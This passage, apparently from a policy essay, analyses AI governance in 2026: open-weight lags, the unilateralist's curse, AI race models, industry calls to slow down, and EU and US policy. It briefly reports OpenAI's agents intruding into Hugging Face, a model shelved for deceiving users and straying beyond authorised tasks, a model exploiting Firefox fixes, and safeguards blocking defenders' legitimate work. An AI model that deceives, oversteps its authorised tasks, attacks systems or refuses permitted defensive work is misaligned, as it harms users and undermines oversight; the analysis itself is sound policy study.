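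Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much difference one country's restraint makes. If China had stopped its companies from publishing, the best remaining open model would probably have been Ergo, and the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. Chinese restraint would therefore have lengthened the lag by 84 days for every country, assuming that Amazon could have built Ergo without learning from Chinese work. American restraint would have made no difference on that date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available. Because the lag depends only on the best open model, a country's restraint lengthens it only if that country released the best one, and only by that model's lead over the best one from elsewhere.

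While only closed models have a new hacking ability, the people who maintain important software can use those models to find and fix its weaknesses. AISI calls this period a window for preparation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get their basic security in order and to use AI in their defences. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar call in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their call as an admission that nobody can keep these capabilities from people who would misuse them for long.

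A security fix protects users only once they install it, and the period before they do has become more dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Organisations that install updates promptly, and software makers that deliver them quickly, gain the most from a delay in a model's release, while a hospital that updates its computers once a year gains very little.

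The window would help less against a biological threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in about eleven months, which was a record, and their developers already had the virus to work on. Six months' warning that a model could help someone make an unknown pathogen would let governments improve disease surveillance and stockpile masks, but not do much else. It's also unclear whether the lag in biology is six months, since AISI tested only cybersecurity and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

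### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly every developer decided that some future model was too dangerous to publish, one might still publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. They imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that it would do more good than harm, and the Earth cools by almost a degree. Even if all the actors want what is best for everyone, such steps are taken too often, because whoever has the most favourable opinion of the step in effect decides for the rest.

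The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of publishing the model, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. The chance that a given actor wrongly sees a harmful release as beneficial is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and if N actors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

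P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For example, if V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly publishing. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about one half.

Now take ten developers who are each only 5 per cent likely to publish a particular dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Changing some of the probabilities shows how much a single actor matters:

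| Ten developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| All at 5% | 40% |
| Nine at 5%, one at 0% | 37% |
| All at 2.5% | 22% |
| Nine at 5%, one at 90% | 94% |
| Nine at 0%, one at 90% | 90% |

Fully persuading one typical developer not to publish lowers the risk by three percentage points, much less than making all ten somewhat more careful. But if one developer is keen to publish, the caution of the other nine makes little difference. This case is about the closest open weights come to supporting claim (b), that a country which sees the risk differently weakens everyone's protection. It applies only if that country has a developer able to build the model and lets it publish.

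The figure of 40 per cent assumes that the ten decide independently, which is doubtful because they read the same research and see many of the same test results. Depending on how their decisions are related, the chance of a release could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if they always made the same choice, and 50 per cent if no two of them would ever publish the same capability, perhaps because there is little to gain from giving away what is already free.

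The chance that at least one developer publishes is lower than 40 per cent if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that early tests make the model look harmless, that each developer then has a 20 per cent chance of publishing, and that nobody publishes otherwise. Each developer still has a 5 per cent chance of publishing overall, but the chance that at least one does falls to 22 per cent. So 40 per cent is towards the top of the possible range for one model. But developers face the same decision with every new generation of models, and two independent rounds at 40 per cent give a 64 per cent chance of at least one release.

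Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that everyone aims at the common good and makes only honest mistakes. Self-interest makes the problem worse than the model implies, because a company that expects to profit from publishing may go ahead even when it correctly estimates the harm to others.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in such a situation become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to follow it. The most obvious is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This would work fairly well for test results, but explaining exactly why a model is dangerous may itself spread dangerous knowledge, and people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

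An actor can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, so it can estimate the release's value on that assumption. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make the actor, using an example in which the true values of possible actions and the errors in the actors' estimates both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1.

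The remaining option is for each actor to leave the decision to a group or an institution, whatever it privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the following year. Within one country, obeying the law can serve the same purpose. This fails between countries, because the country with the most favourable opinion of a release is the most likely to permit it. The curse can therefore remain among governments even if national regulation of open weights removes it among companies.

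The countries able to build the model could avoid this by voting on whether to release it and keeping to the result. But the vote would exclude the many countries that would bear the consequences, and Bostrom and colleagues are unsure whether a country that intends to go ahead regardless should get a vote. If the vote had to be unanimous, the most pessimistic country could block a release that would do a great deal of good.

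One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, states the main objection in its title. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most others with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. These answers don't settle whether unilateral action has mostly done good in the past, but history is a weaker guide to open weights anyway, because one sufficiently bad release could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

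Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that actors who learn from one another's behaviour suffer less from the problem. A developer that sees nine others hold back has good reason to reconsider, but only if it knows that they have comparable models and chose not to publish them. Companies often keep their unreleased models secret.

### Why China's best models are open

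Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, mostly for commercial and political reasons rather than because they think the risk is low. Webster lists several such reasons. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published a capable model in January 2025, it showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought, and the attention helped other start-ups find investors and staff. People who build on Chinese models may also buy Chinese cloud services and view China more favorably. Cheap open models undercut American companies' expensive closed ones, which may please leaders in Beijing who resent American limits on advanced chip sales.

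Those limits also give the companies a practical reason to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. A Chinese official put total downloads of the country's open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), though that figure presumably counts many repeat downloads.

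President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that month that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to publish regardless of the danger, because the same speech called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance openness against security. Beijing can stop a release, so its officials must have found the risks of Kimi K3 and its predecessors acceptable.

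Beijing has begun to formalise that power. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The ministry said the rules were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write malicious software on their own.

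The proposal thus treats weights more strictly than services, as AISI's analysis would suggest, although much of the motive is rivalry with the United States. So far it has stopped very little. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot offered the model as a service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It released them on time. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

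Companies exercise some restraint of their own. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported that Z.ai held back the model's weights to finish safety work. The delay was brief, since the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates their release to August. Two months later, the same model was producing Epoch AI's Firefox attacks.

### The case for openness

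China is not the only dissenter on this question. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 set off an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. OpenAI's Dean Ball warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". But nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, which had an interest in reporting it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian, recounts that by September Washington had considered a ban and decided against it, and a large American laboratory had resumed publishing weights. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

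Supporters of open models have a strong recent example of how they help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against them, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It used an open Chinese model instead, as its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, so a cautious model may refuse to help the victim as well as the attacker. Closed developers could reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. But a power company in Pakistan or Peru would then need a foreign firm, and perhaps that firm's government, to approve it before an emergency.

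Researchers also benefit. AISI points out that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights, and that users can build on an open model knowing the provider cannot alter or withdraw it. Users can also keep their data on their own machines and pay only for the computing. Mozilla gives examples of uses that no large company would have found profitable: a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

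Many of these benefits come from models that are small or well behind the frontier. A rule against publishing only the few models with dangerous abilities would not affect the cassava farmers. The rule would do more harm to the political argument for openness, which is that countries should not have to rely on the United States or China. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly in September that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries jointly build an open frontier model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Delangue went further and called the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

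This argument deserves weight even from people who worry mainly about catastrophe, since using AI to concentrate power is one of the three routes to catastrophe that Bengio names. The argument is incomplete, though, because open weights only remove the need for permission to use a model a country already has. A country that cannot train its own frontier models still depends on Moonshot or Amazon to publish the next one. Thorbecke's point about Beijing applies here, because a government that can stop these releases has leverage over everyone who relies on them.

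In November a group of governments and companies tried to accommodate both sides in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The frontier developers that signed it acknowledge that removing safeguards from models is dangerous, and want to reduce the danger "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". That sentence sets no limit on what anyone may publish. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon did not sign the declaration.

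## Calls to slow down in 2026, and the objection that rivals would not

During 2026 a growing number of people inside the leading AI companies argued for slowing the development of new models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's statement in June that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai drew attention to Anthropic's condition that laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together and verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

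In early July a group of researchers went further and recommended a deal between all the major powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The statement that attracted the most attention, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at the launch, all from companies building frontier models. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT*, a press release in which New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the letter. The signatories asked only that the US government help build tools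 to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

By September several company leaders thought that point had arrived. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

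*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. By 2026, Amodei thought there was plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

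### What Amodei's plan asks for

The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

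Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors can count missiles, though, far more easily than they can measure how much of a company's research its AI does.

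In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the domestic part of the plan into five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a difference Reuters noted, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

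These calls to slow down stop short of a halt. Amodei, the leading advocate of slowing down, still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He therefore accepts much of the case against slowing down.

### How much lead there is to lose

The objection is roughly that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will not, and will catch up and then overtake them. The world would then get the same dangerous technology a little later, from developers who may be less careful and who answer to an authoritarian government. ABC News lists the White House's wish to keep its lead over China among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

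According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He also argues that it has other ways to hold China back, mainly tighter control of chip exports.

By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If every American company had delayed its models by six weeks and Chinese developers had kept to the same schedule, the gap would have been about 51 days. American companies would still be ahead after one such delay, but a third would use up the whole lead unless export controls or some other measure had lengthened it in the meantime.

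This arithmetic probably overstates the disadvantage of a delay somewhat, because a delay by the leading American companies may also slow the Chinese companies that distil their models. A waiting period like Amodei's also delays only the use of a model for research, and the company can keep selling it. But if AI is speeding up AI research, a few weeks may soon matter much more than they did in 2025.

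### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known mathematical treatment of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, restates its rules. Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, which represents how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so each team's score is

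score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, and the precautions of the losers make no difference.

If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

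Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It will cut corners to win if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, that is, if s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e. At any higher level the runner-up would overtake it. The chance of disaster is

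P = 1 − Δ/e

or zero if Δ is at least as large as e.

For example, suppose the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level drops to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk is 80 per cent.

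The model can also describe teams that know less. A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(1 − e + en), and teams that do not even know their own all choose s = μ/(en), with a ceiling of 1 in both cases. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the average chance of disaster works out like this:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 |
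|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A wide range of capabilities (μ = 4) makes it safer, because skill then decides the winner more often than corner-cutting does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams generally take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak gains a reason to skimp on safety.

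The table shows exceptions to this tendency. With moderate enmity and a narrow range of capabilities, learning about the rival as well as oneself lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that countries have less reason to take risks when they learn they are far apart, and more when they learn they are close. Inspections that reveal who is ahead might therefore reduce risk-taking when one country has a large lead but increase it when the race is close.

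The same formulas apply when one country is cautious by itself. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 40 per cent. If the leader's government imposes a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up wins with a level just under 0.5, and the risk rises to 50 per cent. If the government imposes the maximum of 1, the runner-up needs to drop only to just under 0.7 to win, and the risk falls to 30 per cent. An imposed level of 0.9 leaves the risk at 40 per cent. Any level between 0.6 and 0.9 makes the leader lose the race and also raises the risk.

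In this model, the objection is right that a leader who is too cautious loses the lead. Whether that also makes a disaster more likely depends on how cautious the leader is. But the hopeful result for very strict rules should not be relied on much, because it assumes that the runner-up takes every precaution it can while still winning. A government that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to take those precautions.

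The formula Δ/e also applies to the proposal in Amodei's plan to keep tight controls on chip exports. If these controls lengthen the American lead by a fifth, they give American companies a fifth more room for safety, but that gain disappears if the controls also increase Chinese hostility by a fifth.

### When the country behind cuts corners

Armstrong's teams make a single choice, whereas real competitors can wait, learn and catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing over many periods to use a technology that could harm both. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and at level 3 it has mastered the technology and the danger is gone. In every period, a state may move up a level. It then decides whether to wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is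 more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

In a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, the enmity between them, which is less than 1. The results therefore apply only to governments that would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

Stafford and colleagues found that whether a race is safer when the states are level or when one is ahead depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits until the technology is safe. Catching up then raises the shared risk, because the laggard's better chance of winning makes it worth gambling on using the technology early. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology before it is safe because it cannot win otherwise, and the risk falls if it draws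 level.

So slowing down and letting China catch up could make the race more dangerous or safer, depending on how much each government fears the other's victory and how capable the follower is. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they do not seem to fit the model's case of a follower so far behind that it gives up. It is much harder to judge how Beijing would rank an American victory against a shared disaster. The model also concerns states deciding whether to use a strategic technology, which is only loosely similar to a company deciding whether to train or sell an AI system.

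Safety research that is shared with everyone can still increase the total danger for a time. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and even when the states are level they use only the safer version. A discovery that reduced the danger of each use from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the total danger, because states would take a risk they had previously avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help, and they start to help sooner when enmity is high.

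### Whether a rival speeds up, slows down or ignores it

Martin thinks the American companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments are not in this position, because racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its advocates believe. It adds that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

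Much of this dispute depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Under Armstrong's payoffs, described earlier, if two equally capable countries both go slowly and doing so carries no risk, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 1 − e/2. A country that races alone is sure to finish first but runs a chance r of disaster, which is worth 1 − r. Racing alone is therefore better only if r is less than e/2.

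With enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 25 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 40 per cent will go slowly as long as its rival does, but one that puts it at 5 per cent will race regardless. The worried government, expecting this, does better to race too, unless joining in would raise the risk from 40 per cent to more than 60. In this case, because both countries can build the technology, their disagreement weakens everyone's protection, as claim (b) predicts. Better evidence about r would do more to solve the problem than inspectors would.

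Two recent models reach opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain an AI race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players rush to deploy no matter how large the catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much from being first. A shared catastrophe is a weak deterrent because, if the rival will run the risk anyway, a country that holds back suffers the same disaster and also loses the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but only if each country believes that its own restraint affects what the other does.

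The evidence from 2026 is thin, but it includes several cases where developers held back without any agreement. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

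The decision shows that a company in a close race can hold back a finished product without a treaty or a promise from its competitors. It is much weaker evidence that companies would slow the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI had already trained the model and could apply what it had learned to the next one, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly matched the public's. The two would conflict over a model that worked perfectly for customers but was dangerous when used by a few people.

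Anthropic's delay comes closer to a real slowdown. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next models, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and that it said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

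Competitors showed little sign of reacting to either decision. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, too soon for it to have built the model in response, and did not change its schedule. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models. Anthropic made its decision two months after OpenAI, but gave its own reasons. A delay of a few weeks seems to make rivals go neither faster nor slower, but nobody has tried a delay long enough for a rival to change its plans.

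Investors' reactions were mixed. AI shares fell after the September calls, and Martin thinks the stock market gives companies a strong incentive not to slow down. But shares in Anthropic, which had gone public in November, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period. One morning's trading proves little, though it does count against the idea that a company's shares always fall when it acts cautiously.

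The objection also assumes that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites evidence that Americans have misread China's priorities, and argues that the story of a race has damaged cooperation. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as dogma. If they are right, the United States is hurrying partly in response to a race that its own haste helps to create. Still, Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier, and they would presumably use a long American pause to close the gap, whatever Beijing's aims are.

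### Regulators can race too

Governments compete for AI companies as well as for military advantage, which gives them a reason to weaken their rules. An AI developer could avoid strict rules by training its models in another country's data centres, moving its researchers, or keeping a product out of a strict market, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. A credible threat to leave can be enough on its own to make a government reconsider.

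A company can avoid a rule based on where models are trained by training them elsewhere. The EU's AI Act instead applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever it was trained, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. Some have done that for particular products. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

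The EU's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act can look like a sign of a regulatory race. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It affected the Act's "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Companies that make such systems must manage their risks, check data quality, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The EU moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

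The EU did not postpone the rules for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The enforcement powers that the AI Office used to question OpenAI and Anthropic also took effect on schedule.

Foreign competition was part of the reason for the delay, though the Commission's formal justification was mostly practical. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and several member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. But the wider package was about simplification and competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, warning that the rules would hurt Europe's ability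 to compete. The Commission refused, but in September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose competitiveness report had set much of the EU's economic agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed one two months later.

Fear of falling behind probably made the Commission readier to accept a practical excuse, but the episode is weak evidence of a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk. The postponed duties mostly protect people in Europe from unfair or unreliable decisions, and a job applicant in Lyon who gets a worse screening system does not endanger anyone in Lagos. The companies also asked for a pause on the frontier rules and did not get it. One likely reason is that few frontier developers are European, so those rules mainly burden foreign companies. A country with frontier developers of its own would find it harder to refuse a pause.

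### When strict rules spread

Competition between regulators can also push standards up. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A global company that sells in the EU often finds it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to maintain separate versions of its products. Having paid to comply, it may then want its own government to impose similar rules on its domestic competitors. Other governments copy EU laws directly, as many did with the 2018 data protection law.

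Bradford sets several conditions. The market must be too large to abandon, the regulator must be able to enforce strict rules, and the regulated consumers must be unable to move. The company must also be unable to divide its product cheaply by country. The Grok affair did not meet this last condition, because xAI could block the images country by country.

Safety work done before release is harder to limit to one market. A developer usually trains one frontier model for the whole world, so if it tests whether that model can help with biological weapons because the EU requires it, people in every country benefit. Securing the model's weights against theft also protects people everywhere. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for the rules that matter most to catastrophic risk than for rules about what a chatbot may show.

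The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has already had some success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to tell the AI Office more than they publish, so foreign governments gain more from the precautions than from the information. Two months after the code appeared, California passed its own law on frontier models, with similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports. American companies' voluntary policies influenced both texts, so it is hard to say how much California took from the EU.

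The effect weakens when a developer does not need European customers. Moonshot can publish a model's weights from Beijing, and Europeans can download them whether or not Moonshot has met its duties under the Act. A model that a company uses only for its own research may never reach the European market, and recursive self-improvement would happen during this internal research. Amodei's speed limit is aimed at that stage, so the governments of the countries where the research takes place would have to impose it.

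## The United States and the AI safety declarations of 2026

Most of the leading AI companies do their research in the United States, so a limit like Amodei's would depend heavily on the US government. The government signed the early international declarations on AI safety but did not join the two main ones of 2026. The United States is the clearest case of a country that develops AI but rejects international rules on it, although it acted much more strictly at home that year than its speeches suggested.

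### What Washington signed, and when it stopped

The United States and China were among the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe risks, such as AI that helps terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories.

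American policy changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported that around 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement of a summit in Paris that February, but the United States and Britain refused. They refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities, which include narrower digital divides, trustworthy AI and less market concentration, so a government worried about catastrophe had little to gain by signing.

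| Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as of 25 September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Declaration, as of 10 November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |

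A missing signature is poor evidence of how seriously a government takes the risk. Britain declined to sign two of the five texts while running one of the best-known government institutes for testing frontier models. The reasons the US president gave and the actions of US agencies are better evidence of what the United States objects to.

### Trump's reasons

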